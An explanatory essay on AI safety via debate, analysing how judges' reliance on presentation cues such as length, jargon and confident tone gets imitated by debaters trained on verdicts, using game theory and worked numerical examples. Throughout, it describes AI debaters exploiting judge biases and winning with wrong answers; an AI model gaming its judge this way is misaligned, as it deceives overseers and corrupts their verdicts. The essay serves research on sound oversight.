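# Fixed judging rules based on presentation, and why debaters learn to imitate them

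## How an AI debate is judged and what a presentation cue is

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI models argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the model that convinces the judge is rewarded. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a limit of ordinary training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more common. That works while people can tell good outputs from bad ones. They often can't when a proof is thousands of pages long or an answer has a subtle flaw, but an opposing model rewarded for winning the debate might be able to find the flaw and show it to them.

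In an AI debate, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit, and the judge picks a winner. Whatever one debater gains, the other loses. In Irving and colleagues' running example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only this one line of argument, not everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. The hope is that two strong players, each looking for the other's weak point, will bring up the fact that decides the question.

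The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only their own). They treat whether the claim holds in a given setting as an empirical question, and they discuss the worry that training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive.

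"AI Safety via Debate" supports the claim with an experiment that used no language. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit. One argued for the right label and the other for a wrong one by taking turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that saw only those pixels. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Given six pixels from a debate, it sided with the honest player for 88.9% of images. Because the debaters could only reveal pixels, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a debater can also choose its words.

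Evidence from debates in words suggests, but doesn't settle, that debaters do better when they argue for the correct answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, rated five debater set-ups by how often they won, and all five did better when arguing for the correct answer. However, the models had already been trained for honesty, which may have made them poor liars. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs, yet their arguments against those beliefs tended to be rated higher in side-by-side comparisons of quality. A model's beliefs can be false, but the result still hints that the argument that looks better may not be the one that wins.

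### When the verdict becomes a reward

One way to study debate is to have two models argue, give the transcript to a judge and count how often the verdict is right, without training the debaters on the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues did this in 2024. They call their results only a proxy for debate as a training method, because the theoretical guarantee of accurate supervision applies only after the debaters have finished training on the judge's signal.

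Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a way to train models. They point out that a trained model can state its answer without debating when someone uses it. By then, the debates in training have already shaped which answers and arguments the model produces.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses debate in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model supplies the ratings. One debater solves a mathematics problem and the other criticises the solution. A weaker judge model then reads the exchange eight separate times and votes each time. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The training algorithm makes the better-rewarded responses more likely, and the cycle repeats. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein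 and Michael, 2024) used a finer-grained reward, the confidence the judge would place in the debater's side by the end of the debate.

Suppose that the judge slightly favors long arguments. If it only scores finished transcripts, this bias makes its verdicts somewhat less accurate when the wrong side wrote more. But if its verdicts are used to train a debater, the bias also changes how the debater argues. When an extra paragraph flips one vote in eight, it raises the average reward by 0.125, whether or not the paragraph is any good, and the next round of training makes extra paragraphs a bit more common. Repeated training is enough to lengthen the arguments, even if the debater is never told about the bias and doesn't plan to exploit it, which is why the 2026 experiment ended up with a word limit on critiques.

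In a halfway arrangement, a debater drafts several speeches and submits only the most persuasive. In the 2024 experiments, the debater model wrote four drafts and chose among them itself. This applies some pressure towards whatever persuades, but much less than thousands of updates would, and the pressure doesn't build up from one debate to the next.

### Who chooses the side

Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own answers, and allowed both to choose the same one, so that neither would have to lie. Most experiments with language models have instead assigned one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, so the experimenter knows who is defending which. For example, a prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructs each debater to "use both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric", describes winning as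 the primary objective, and forbids conceding.

In a proposer-critic debate, one model chooses and presents an answer, and another examines it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic can agree or disagree with the proposer, and the judge decides whether the proposed solution is right, so both models can win or both can lose. The 2026 training experiment also had a proposer and a critic, but there the critic gained whenever the judge rejected the solution, so it always had a reason to object.

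Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge with no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, with a consultant who argues for the correct answer half of the time and for a wrong one the other half. The consultant had twice the space of a single debater, so the judge read the same amount of argument per round in both settings. With human debaters and consultants, judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it would have given anyway. Arnesen and colleagues added a double version, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate has seen the other's, so any remaining advantage of debate must come from rebuttal.

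These differences matter for presentation because they determine what a wrong debater is like. Under assigned sides the advocate of a wrong answer has often read the text that refutes it, and the strain of arguing against that text could conceivably leak into its manner. A proposer with a wrong answer has more often just made a mistake, and it may well defend the mistake exactly as it would defend a correct solution. A judge who listens for the sound of a liar will then hear nothing. The 2024 results on open consultancy fit this: judges were about as convinced by consultants who had chosen a wrong answer as by those who had chosen the right one. (The questions that consultants got wrong were probably also harder to judge, so manner need not be the whole explanation.)

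### What counts as presentation

A presentation cue is a feature of how an argument is put that a debater can change without changing what the argument claims or proves. Take a dispute over when a ship sailed. One debater might write:

> The ship left on Thursday. The harbour log gives its departure as 6 p.m. that day.

Or the same debater might write:

> Examination of the contemporaneous port documentation establishes that the vessel's egress took place on Thursday, the harbour log giving a departure time of 18:00 hours on the date in question.

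Both passages make the same claim and cite the same evidence, so a judge who checks the log for the entry will get the same result with either one. If the judge finds the longer passage more believable, it is because of the length and the jargon. Another judge might respond to the same cue in the opposite direction and find the longer passage less believable, on the theory that people with a good case speak plainly.

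*BiasScope* (2026) defines length bias as a preference for longer or shorter outputs regardless of their quality, and *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found both. Soumik gave five judge models 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long, so a fair judge should have called a tie. Each model's score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o near zero and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. Claude's score amounts to only six net verdicts out of 50, which is weak evidence of a real preference for shorter answers. These are all older models, and newer versions may have different preferences.

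Presentation can't always be separated from content. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one AI debate about a detective mystery. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches. The jargon rewrites changed only the wording, so they test presentation better than the wordy rewrites, which also added a supporting reason that judges may have been weighing. The other two kinds of rewrite used logical fallacies or moved information earlier. Across all four kinds, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, though no single kind had a statistically significant effect. The researchers had also kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure describes rewrites already selected as likely to work.

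Borrowed authority is another mixed case. The test set in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds scholarly jargon and fabricated citations to wrong answers. The jargon is presentation, but a fabricated citation is a false statement that somebody can look up.

Confidence is the most awkward cue because it can be either content or presentation. The same test set pairs "It is definitively established that" with "It is possible that", which make different claims if taken literally. Irving and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack an overstatement. The stated confidence is then content, and a debater can lose by getting it wrong. But confident wording is often a habit or a tactic. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes speakers who hedge out of politeness and strengthen their statements to persuade. Habits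 also vary by language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 80% of the certainty markers GPT-4o produced in Mandarin were strengthening ones, against 42% in English. A judge would need to know how freely a speaker uses "certainly" before reading it as a report of the evidence.

Such markers are also easy to count and alter. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measures hedging with a list of words such as "might", "perhaps" and "unclear", and confidence with a list of words such as "clearly" and "definitely", skipping any that closely follow a negation. A debater could replace words from one list with words from the other without changing its argument. The markers' effect on a listener may also change within a single debate. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites research in which confident speakers seem persuasive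 at first but lose credibility once someone proves them wrong.

### Messages that a liar can and cannot copy

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Length is an example. Soumik's judges nearly always preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was a truncated copy of it, and they were right to, since the longer one was more complete. But if a judge rewards length itself, debaters with nothing to add will also write more.

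How far that goes depends on what the cue costs to copy. Game theorists distinguish three kinds of message:

- *Cheap talk* costs every sender the same. Tone, jargon and hedging mostly belong here, since a language model can produce one wording about as easily as another.
- *Costly signals* cost a liar more than an honest sender. Committing early to a detailed story can work this way, because a liar has to keep the story consistent with facts that don't fit it.
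- *Hard evidence* is a message that a liar cannot send, because the evidence does not exist. Nobody can produce a word-for-word quotation of a sentence that the source lacks, provided that somebody checks.

The digit experiment contains both costly signals and hard evidence. The honest player won 88.9% of six-pixel games when the liar had to name its false label before the first pixel, but only 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a label. The pixels were hard evidence because neither player could invent one. Certified quotes were also hard evidence in the reading debates of Michael and colleagues. The interface highlighted them in yellow, so the judge knew that they came verbatim from a story the judge could not read.

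Real evidence can still mislead. The liar in the digit game won mostly by using real pixels to pass other digits off as an 8 or a 9, such as a 5 as an 8. The rules let players reveal only the bright parts of the image, so an honest player arguing for the 5 could not point to the dark gap where an 8 would have had a stroke.

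## The argument that a fixed cue rule will be imitated

Human debaters already change their style to suit judges. In a comment on a 2026 forum post, *suggestions for improving debate protocols in ai safety*, David Africa wrote that speakers end up misusing buzzwords such as "structural reasons", or talking very fast, because judges reward it. Africa reports having won the biggest debating tournament in the world and judged its final a year later. He added that something similar seems to happen in AI debate, based on a few experiments of his own, but he gave no figures. The post describes American policy debate, where many speakers read at about 300 words a minute to fit as many arguments as possible into a fixed time. Ethan Elasky, another former debater who now studies AI debate, replied that speakers in the formats under the most pressure often don't debate the announced topic.

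All of this is anecdote from people who know the activity well. Of the two habits Africa mentions, fast speech gets more arguments into the time, so a judge who rewards it may partly be rewarding content, but a buzzword used incorrectly adds no content. Presumably good debaters used "structural reasons" for a real kind of argument, judges came to associate the phrase with those debaters, and weaker debaters then learned to say it too.

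### Why a cue stops working once the judge uses it

There is a short argument that the same thing will happen to AI debaters under any fixed cue rule. Call a debater honest if it defends the correct answer and dishonest if it defends a wrong one. A cue is informative if honest debaters show it more often, or less often, than dishonest ones do. The argument then goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a cue is informative after the debaters have finished adapting to the judge. A judge who wants to be right will favour one value of it, either the cue's presence or its absence.
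2. Both debaters can produce the favoured value at the same cost, and the judge's verdict is their only source of reward. So producing it pays for both of them.
3. Both therefore produce it every time. Honest and dishonest debaters now look alike on the cue, so it isn't informative, which contradicts the first step.

Debaters can exploit a fixed rule whether it rewards a style or penalises one. A judge who distrusts jargon in effect rewards plain wording, which debaters can imitate as easily as jargon. The favoured style also helps a debater who is mistaken as much as one who is deliberately lying.

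The argument rules out a cue that is both informative and in use. If no judge acts on a cue, debaters gain nothing by changing it, and it may keep distinguishing honest from dishonest debaters indefinitely. This is a problem for a researcher who finds such a cue in old transcripts, since it may have stayed informative only because no judge was acting on it.

Irving and colleagues note that two debaters cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. The judge then has only the debaters' presentation to go on. A judge might notice that the calmer debater in such debates has usually been right, and start to side with whoever sounds calmer. Training would soon make both debaters calm, and the judge would be back to guessing.

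### Cheap talk and adversarial Goodhart

Economists have studied a more general version of this problem since Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which modelled a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under fairly standard assumptions, cheap talk is more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike.

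In a textbook example, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and the receiver has to guess it. The sender wants the guess to be 0.05 too high. The sender can't credibly report the exact number, because if the receiver believed the report, the sender would inflate it. But the sender can credibly report whether the number is below about 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47. These ranges are wide enough that claiming the next one up would raise the guess further than the sender wants. If the sender wants a much higher guess, no report is credible, and the receiver learns nothing.

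A debater with an assigned side is at the far end of this scale. It earns a reward when the judge picks its side, whether or not that side is true, so honest and dishonest debaters both do best by using whichever tone the judge trusts.

An AI debate has two senders with opposed interests, whereas Crawford and Sobel's model had one. Opponents can expose each other's false claims, but this doesn't help with tone. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed a simple model called feature debate, in which debaters take turns revealing single facts about the world and the judge can check one of them. They left lies out of the analysis, reasoning that an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could then test and penalise it. If a debater merely sounds confident, its opponent has no false statement to point out and the judge has nothing to test.

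The argument is also a case of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimization collapses the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy used for it. They sort these effects by cause. In *adversarial Goodhart*, the cause is an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever relies on the proxy. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a 2017 post in which Garrabrant first set out the categories, gives the example of aspiring professional basketball players who lie about their height. In a debate, the goal is a correct verdict, the proxy is the cue, and the agent is the debater.

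Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial cases further, and the one closest to debate is the "cobra effect". The name comes from a story, which may not be true, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Before the reward, a dead cobra was a good sign that there was one fewer cobra around. The reward made it a less reliable sign by giving people a reason to breed cobras. Similarly, a judge who favours a cue gives debaters a reason to fake it, which they didn't have before the cue won debates.

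"Adversarial" may be too strong a word for a debater that drifted into a style only because training rewarded it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) distinguishes this kind of drift from deliberate manipulation. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model, which is trained to predict how people would rate an answer, may learn to score length. Selecting answers by its scores will then yield longer answers that are no better. The paper calls this *causal Goodhart* and reserves the adversarial label for a model that actively manipulates the proxy, which the models of the time were too weak to do. The distinction affects how worried one should be about the debater, but it hardly matters for the judge, because the transcript is the same whether the debater drifted into the favoured style or adopted it as a plan.

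### A worked example

These numbers are invented to illustrate the argument. Honest debaters show some cue in 70% of their debates and dishonest debaters show it in 40% of theirs, independently of each other. If only one debater shows the cue, the judge sides with that debater. If both or neither show it, the judge decides on content and is right 65% of the time.

At first the rule helps. In 42% of debates (0.7 × 0.6), only the honest debater shows the cue, and the judge gets all of those right. In 12% (0.3 × 0.4), only the dishonest debater shows it, and the judge gets all of those wrong. In the other 46%, the judge relies on content and is right 65% of the time, which adds 29.9 points (0.46 × 0.65). Total accuracy is 71.9%, almost seven points higher than from judging on content alone.

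Suppose the debaters now train against this judge. A dishonest debater that leaves the cue out wins only 10.5% of the time, because it automatically loses whenever its opponent shows the cue. If it shows the cue, it wins 54.5% of the time. If dishonest debaters learn to always show the cue while honest debaters don't change, accuracy falls to 45.5%, which is worse than a coin toss. Once honest debaters also learn to always show it, the judge decides every debate on content, and accuracy returns to 65%.

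The same thing happens when the judge penalises the cue by siding with whichever debater alone lacks it. Suppose honest debaters show the cue 40% of the time and dishonest ones 70%. Accuracy again starts at 71.9%, drops to 39% when dishonest debaters stop showing the cue, and rises to 65% when everyone has stopped. In the table, the "favoured style" means showing the cue in the first three rows and leaving it out in the last three.

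| Rule and stage | Only the honest debater has the favoured style | Only the dishonest debater has it | Both or neither have it | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the cue: at the start | 42% | 12% | 46% | 71.9% |
| Reward the cue: dishonest debaters always show it | 0% | 30% | 70% | 45.5% |
| Reward the cue: everyone shows it | 0% | 0% | 100% | 65% |
| Penalise the cue: at the start | 42% | 12% | 46% | 71.9% |
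| Penalise the cue: dishonest debaters drop it | 0% | 40% | 60% | 39% |
| Penalise the cue: everyone drops it | 0% | 0% | 100% | 65% |

The middle stage is the worst because the rule can no longer help but can still hurt. Once dishonest debaters always have the favoured style, an honest debater can never be the only one with it. But some honest debaters still lack it, and the judge rules against every one of them without looking at the content. In general, if a share *h* of honest debaters and a share *d* of dishonest debaters have the favoured style, and the judge's accuracy on content is *c*, then

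accuracy = *h*(1 − *d*) + *c*[*hd* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*)].

When *d* reaches 1, this reduces to *hc*. The penalty therefore does worse than the reward in the middle stage, because 70% of honest debaters had the favoured style in the first version and only 60% in the second.

The rule starts doing harm well before imitation is complete. When only one debater shows the rewarded cue, siding with that debater is initially right 78% of the time, compared with 65% for judging on content. The rule's accuracy in these debates falls below 65% once dishonest debaters show the cue more than about 56% of the time. Honest debaters still show it 70% of the time at that point, so the cue is still informative, and a researcher who looked only at those two rates would see no reason to drop the rule.

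The deep dip in the table depends on honest debaters being slow to adapt. If they are the first to show the cue every time, accuracy rises to 86% before falling to 65%, and anyone who measured it partway through training might conclude that the rule worked. If both sides close the gap to 100% cue use at the same pace, accuracy falls from 71.9% to 65% and never goes lower.

Honest debaters often won't be slower than dishonest ones to adopt the cue, because they gain from it too. In self-play, where one model argues both sides, a style learned on one side probably carries over to the other. A lag is more likely when something holds the honest debater back. Irving and colleagues suggest that people may be inclined to tell the truth in ways that AI debaters would not be, and such people may be reluctant to sound surer than they are. Adopting the cue may also change what the debater claims. If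 the judge penalises hedging and the honest debater's evidence is mixed, it can drop the hedges only by overstating its case.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a *strong* one, under which it is harmful. The example's middle stage resembles the strong case, and its end roughly matches the weak one. The parallel is loose because their distinction depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal takes extreme values, whereas the difference here depends on which debaters have adapted.

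### Gaming and improvement

People also respond to rules in ways that the rule-maker would welcome. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the example of a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants find out and contribute more. If writing open-source code makes people better engineers, the rule has produced *improvement*, because the applicant's skill has risen along with the company's prediction about the applicant. If skilled engineers merely happen to contribute more, the extra contributions raise the prediction but not the skill, which Miller and colleagues call *gaming*.

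The model has two parts. The first describes how people respond to a scoring rule *f*. Someone with features *x* chooses the change *a* that maximises *f*(*x* + *a*) − *c*(*a*; *x*), the score after the change minus the cost of making it. The second is a causal model of how the change affects the quality that the score is meant to predict. The improvement due to a rule is the average of that quality after everyone has responded, minus the average before.

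When the experimenter assigns the sides, improvement in this sense is always zero. The judge is trying to predict whether a claim is true, and that was settled before the debate began. For example, learning to describe a ship's departure better doesn't change the day it sailed. A strict reading of the definition would therefore count every adaptation by a debater with an assigned side as gaming, which seems too harsh as a general verdict on debate training. A debater that learns to find the right entry in the harbour log doesn't make its claim any truer, but it does give the judge a better reason to believe the claim, which imitating a presentation cue does not.

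A proposer picks the answer it will defend, so it can improve by learning to solve more problems correctly. The judge then accepts more of its answers, and more of them are correct. In Kovařík and Carey's model, debaters first choose answers and then argue, and once the answers are chosen, the rewards depend only on the arguments. Assigning the sides removes the first phase, which is the only point at which a debater could switch to a better claim. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters who chose their own answers would convince the judge by revealing subtle arguments "rather than misleading salesmanship".

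A fixed cue rule works against that hope because it gives a proposer an easier way to win than finding a better answer. In the worked example, accuracy returned to 65% because both debaters had the cue and their advantages cancelled. When the judge sees only one proposal, there is no rival to cancel its advantage. If a confident tone makes the judge more likely to accept a solution, and every proposer adopts that tone, the judge will keep accepting too many wrong solutions unless something else offsets the effect.

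Miller and colleagues show that a rule can still improve quality even when it rewards only a symptom of it. In their example, one feature raises quality, quality raises a second feature, and the rule scores only the second. People could fake the second feature directly, but if changing both features together is easier than changing the second alone, they will work on the first as well, and their quality will rise. A judge who rewards fully worked solutions might benefit from this if the easiest way for a model to produce convincing working is to work through the problem. This seems unlikely to apply to tone or jargon, which a language model can produce without understanding the question any better.

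A correlation is not enough to tell the two situations apart. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that reliably produces improvement is as hard as working out which features cause which. A judge who knows only that confident debaters have tended to be right does not know these causal relationships.

### What the argument assumes

The debaters must be able to learn the rule from the verdicts they train on. Kovařík and Carey recommend treating the judge as part of the rules of the game rather than as another player, and debaters can learn how an unchanging judge decides, much as a chess program learns chess. In the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge stayed fixed, and the players had full access to it and explored 10,000 possible continuations before each move. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were scattered across the digits, so the liar's habit of faking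 8s and 9s shows that it had found where the judge was weakest. Those players exploited the judge through their choice of evidence, but a similar search would also find a weakness for a style.

Debaters that argue in words usually can't simulate the judge thousands of times per move, but they do get a reward after each debate. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports that models trained against AI judges learn to exploit the judges' errors. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping a proxy secret, as an employer might not tell staff which metrics it uses, but adds that this is unlikely to work against a superintelligent adversary. Secrecy also seems a weak defence against ordinary training, since every reward reveals a little about the proxy. But training can only reinforce a style that the debater already uses occasionally, and a rule that keeps changing may be harder to learn.

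The argument also assumes that producing the cue is equally burdensome for both sides. Imitation requires only that the burden on a dishonest debater be smaller than its gain. At the start of the worked example, the cue adds 44 percentage points to its chance of winning, so a slight extra burden would not deter it. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, reached a related result for a sender who has both free messages and messages that are burdensome to falsify. As the burden of falsifying shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. The argument here does not cover a cue that is much more burdensome for a liar than for an honest debater.

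The argument also assumes that only winning affects the reward. A debater might pass up a winning style if the reward also includes a penalty for every extra word, or if earlier training has left it reluctant to exaggerate. The penalty lasts as long as the designers keep it, but the reluctance is less likely to last, because training on verdicts rewards the debater each time it exaggerates and wins. Rewarding honesty directly would solve the problem, but only on questions where somebody already knows the truth, and debate is meant for questions where nobody does.

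The argument does not apply to a judge who ignores the cue, because using the cue then wins no debates and training does not reinforce it. In the worked example, such a judge is right 65% of the time at every stage. This is 6.9 points less accurate at the start than a judge who uses the cue, but it avoids a later drop of 19.5 points under the reward rule or 26 under the penalty.

The judge may not be able to ignore the cue completely. A judge who has resolved to ignore length may still find longer arguments more convincing, and whatever bias remains acts as a weaker cue rule. Suppose the judge in the reward version still follows the cue in one out of ten of the debates where only one side shows it, and decides the rest on content. The cue then gives a dishonest debater an advantage of 4.4 points at the start instead of 44. Training can still act on an advantage of that size, so debaters may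 well end up imitating the cue anyway. But accuracy at the worst stage is about 63% instead of 45.5%, so an imperfect attempt to ignore a cue still helps considerably.

A judge also can't deliberately ignore a cue that nobody has noticed. If longer arguments stop winning, training will still reinforce whatever else wins, which might be section headings or a habit of restating the question.

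## The argument that presentation can stay informative

The imitation argument assumes that dishonest debaters can produce a cue as easily as honest ones, that a judge acts on any informative cue, and that the judging rule stays the same while debaters adapt. Anyone who thinks presentation can stay informative has to deny at least one of these assumptions. Economists and computer scientists have studied cases where each one fails, but mostly with job and loan applicants, and language models differ from those applicants in ways that matter here.

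### When a cue costs a liar more

Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973) explains how a signal can stay informative even though everyone would like to fake it. Employers in Spence's model can see whether an applicant has a degree but not how able the applicant is. Getting a degree is less of a burden for able applicants than for others. If employers pay graduates more, the extra pay can be enough to make a degree worthwhile for able applicants but not for anyone else. Only able applicants then get degrees, so employers are right to pay graduates more, even if the course teaches nothing useful.

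For a debater, the equivalent of the extra pay is the increase in its chance of winning when it shows the cue. The cue separates honest from dishonest debaters when

honest debater's cost < gain from the cue < dishonest debater's cost,

with the costs measured on the same scale as the gain. Suppose that showing the cue adds 0.30 to the chance of winning, and that it costs an honest debater 0.10 and a dishonest one 0.40. An honest debater comes out 0.20 ahead by showing it, while a dishonest debater would end up 0.10 behind. Only honest debaters show the cue, and a judge can safely rely on it.

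Now suppose training makes dishonest debaters better at producing the cue, so that their cost falls to 0.20. Showing it gains them 0.10 on net, so they all do. The judge then learns nothing from the cue, because honest and dishonest debaters both show it. Game theorists call this outcome pooling. Honest debaters are worse off than if the judge had never cared about the cue, because they still bear the 0.10 cost of showing it without standing out.

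The judge could respond by relying on the cue less. If the gain drops to 0.15, honest debaters still come out 0.05 ahead and dishonest ones 0.05 behind, so the cue works again. The judge can keep lowering the gain until the dishonest debaters' cost falls to 0.10. That equals the honest debaters' cost, so no gain can fall between the two.

It isn't obvious what these costs would be for a language model, which doesn't get tired or pay tuition. Mostly they would have to be debates it loses for some other reason. Giving specific details could plausibly cause such losses. A debater who says that the harbour log has the ship leaving at 6 p.m. takes a bigger risk than one who says it left in the evening. An honest debater can copy such details from the record, but a liar has to invent some of them, and each invention gives the opponent something to refute. Having to stay consistent over many turns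 may also make a liar lose more often, as early commitment did in the digit experiment.

But detail and consistency are probably not presentation cues. A departure time is an extra claim about the world, and rewording two contradictory statements doesn't remove the contradiction. The liar is also worse off only if somebody catches the false detail or the contradiction. A judge who rewards detail without checking it gives the liar the same advantage as an honest debater, since a language model can invent a departure time as quickly as it can report one. Without checking, a judge can see only the appearance of detail (exact figures) and of consistency ("as I said in my first speech"), and both are easy to produce. So the argument that some features are harder for liars to produce works best for features that the judge or the opponent could check anyway.

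Under a word limit, using words for style leaves less room for evidence, whether or not anyone checks the claims. But this may put honest debaters at a disadvantage, because an honest debater with a lot of good evidence gives up more by adding a confident preamble than a liar with little to say.

Honesty training might also make an honest presentation harder to imitate, if it leaves a model less fluent when it argues for something it believes to be false. A judge might learn to detect this difference in presentation. But training on verdicts would probably reduce the difference, as in the fall from 0.40 to 0.20, just as it would reduce a reluctance to exaggerate.

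### Setting the rule with manipulation in mind

A judge who expects imitation can allow for it in advance. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) describes this as a game between a Jury (any decision-maker) and a Contestant. The Jury first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people based on their features. The Contestant sees the rule and changes those features wherever acceptance is worth the effort or expense. The Jury wants the rule that will be most accurate after the Contestant responds, which may be quite different from the rule that best fits the original data.

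Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a credit score of at least 600, and that 600 is the right cut-off as long as nobody tries to influence their score. Then people learn that they can add up to 50 points by changing how they use their credit cards, which makes them no more likely to repay. If the bank raises the cut-off to 650, everyone who deserves a loan can still reach it and nobody else can. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022), in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, show that this kind of shift restores perfect accuracy in a model where raising a score is equally hard for every applicant. They add that it may not be the best rule, because it doesn't encourage applicants to become better borrowers.

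The bank's solution works because applicants start from different positions and can change them only by a limited amount. Neither is true of a debater's tone, because honest and dishonest debaters can both sound as confident as the judge requires from the first word.

Hardt and colleagues prove that the Jury can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy for a natural class of cost functions, even if it has to learn about the Contestants from examples. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that their assumption is unrealistic, because it implies that for any two sets of features, at least one can be changed into the other at zero cost. The assumption is realistic enough for tone, since a model can switch effortlessly between a plain and a formal tone. But the best achievable accuracy is then no higher than the Jury would get by ignoring tone. *On the Computational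 Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, for cost functions in general, finding even a locally optimal rule is at least as hard as a large family of search problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

Another way to account for imitation is to give the cue less weight than its current accuracy would justify. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a setting where data becomes less informative the more decisions depend on it. They show that a decision-maker should commit to underusing the data, because this preserves more of its information and makes decisions more accurate.

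For example, suppose the numbers in the earlier worked example stay the same, but a debater who wouldn't normally show the cue will add it only if doing so raises their chance of winning by more than 0.20. If the judge always sides with the only debater showing the cue, adding it raises a dishonest debater's chance of winning by 0.44 and an honest debater's by 0.47. Both gains are larger than 0.20, so everyone adds the cue, and accuracy falls from 71.9% to 65%.

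If the judge instead follows the cue in only 40% of the debates where just one side shows it, and decides the others on content, the gains from adding the cue shrink to about 0.18 and 0.19. Both are less than 0.20, so no debater adapts, and accuracy stays at about 67.8%. The judge gives up four percentage points of accuracy that it would have lost anyway and keeps nearly three. The cue therefore stays informative while the judge uses it, contrary to the imitation argument.

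The commitment is hard to keep, because the cue is still informative and the judge could do better in the next debate by following it every time. A designer could help by scoring content and cue separately and fixing the weight on each, since a language model told only to give confidence "a little weight" may give it much more. The scheme also depends on how hard the cue is to fake, set here at 0.20. Frankel and Kartik's advice is therefore useful for cues that are somewhat hard to fake. For tone and jargon, which take almost no effort to add, it mainly delays the point at which debaters learn to imitate them.

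### Learning which features matter

A judge who doesn't know which features are easy to fake might find out by watching how people respond to different rules. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, give the example of a car insurer that charges less to people who have taken a driving course. Existing records can't easily show whether the courses make people drive better or careful drivers are more likely to take them. But if the insurer offers the discount and more people take the course, it can see whether they go on to have fewer accidents. Each rule works as an experiment, which avoids the difficulty that Miller and colleagues identified in working out causes from existing data alone. One algorithm Shavit and colleagues propose rewards a different feature in each part of the population at the same time, then compares the outcomes.

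The insurer may not need to plan the experiments. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) considers a decision-maker who periodically refits a simple statistical model to all the data collected so far. In the paper's example, a university finds that school grades and the make of car applicants' parents arrive in on visiting day both predict success. If it rewards the car, families rent expensive cars, the correlation with later success weakens, and the next admissions formula gives cars less weight. The correlation with grades holds when the university rewards them, because students work harder. Under the paper's assumptions, repeated refitting eventually produces accurate estimates of how much each feature affects the outcome.

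Both methods require the decision-maker to see the true outcome. An insurer learns who had an accident, but a judge in the debates that matter most never learns which side was right. Researchers could run the experiments on questions with known answers. For example, they could train some proposers with a judge who rewards fully worked steps and others with one who rewards a confident tone, then check which group's solutions become more correct. This seems well worth trying, though the result might not carry over to harder questions, where a proposer has more room to write steps that look right but are wrong.

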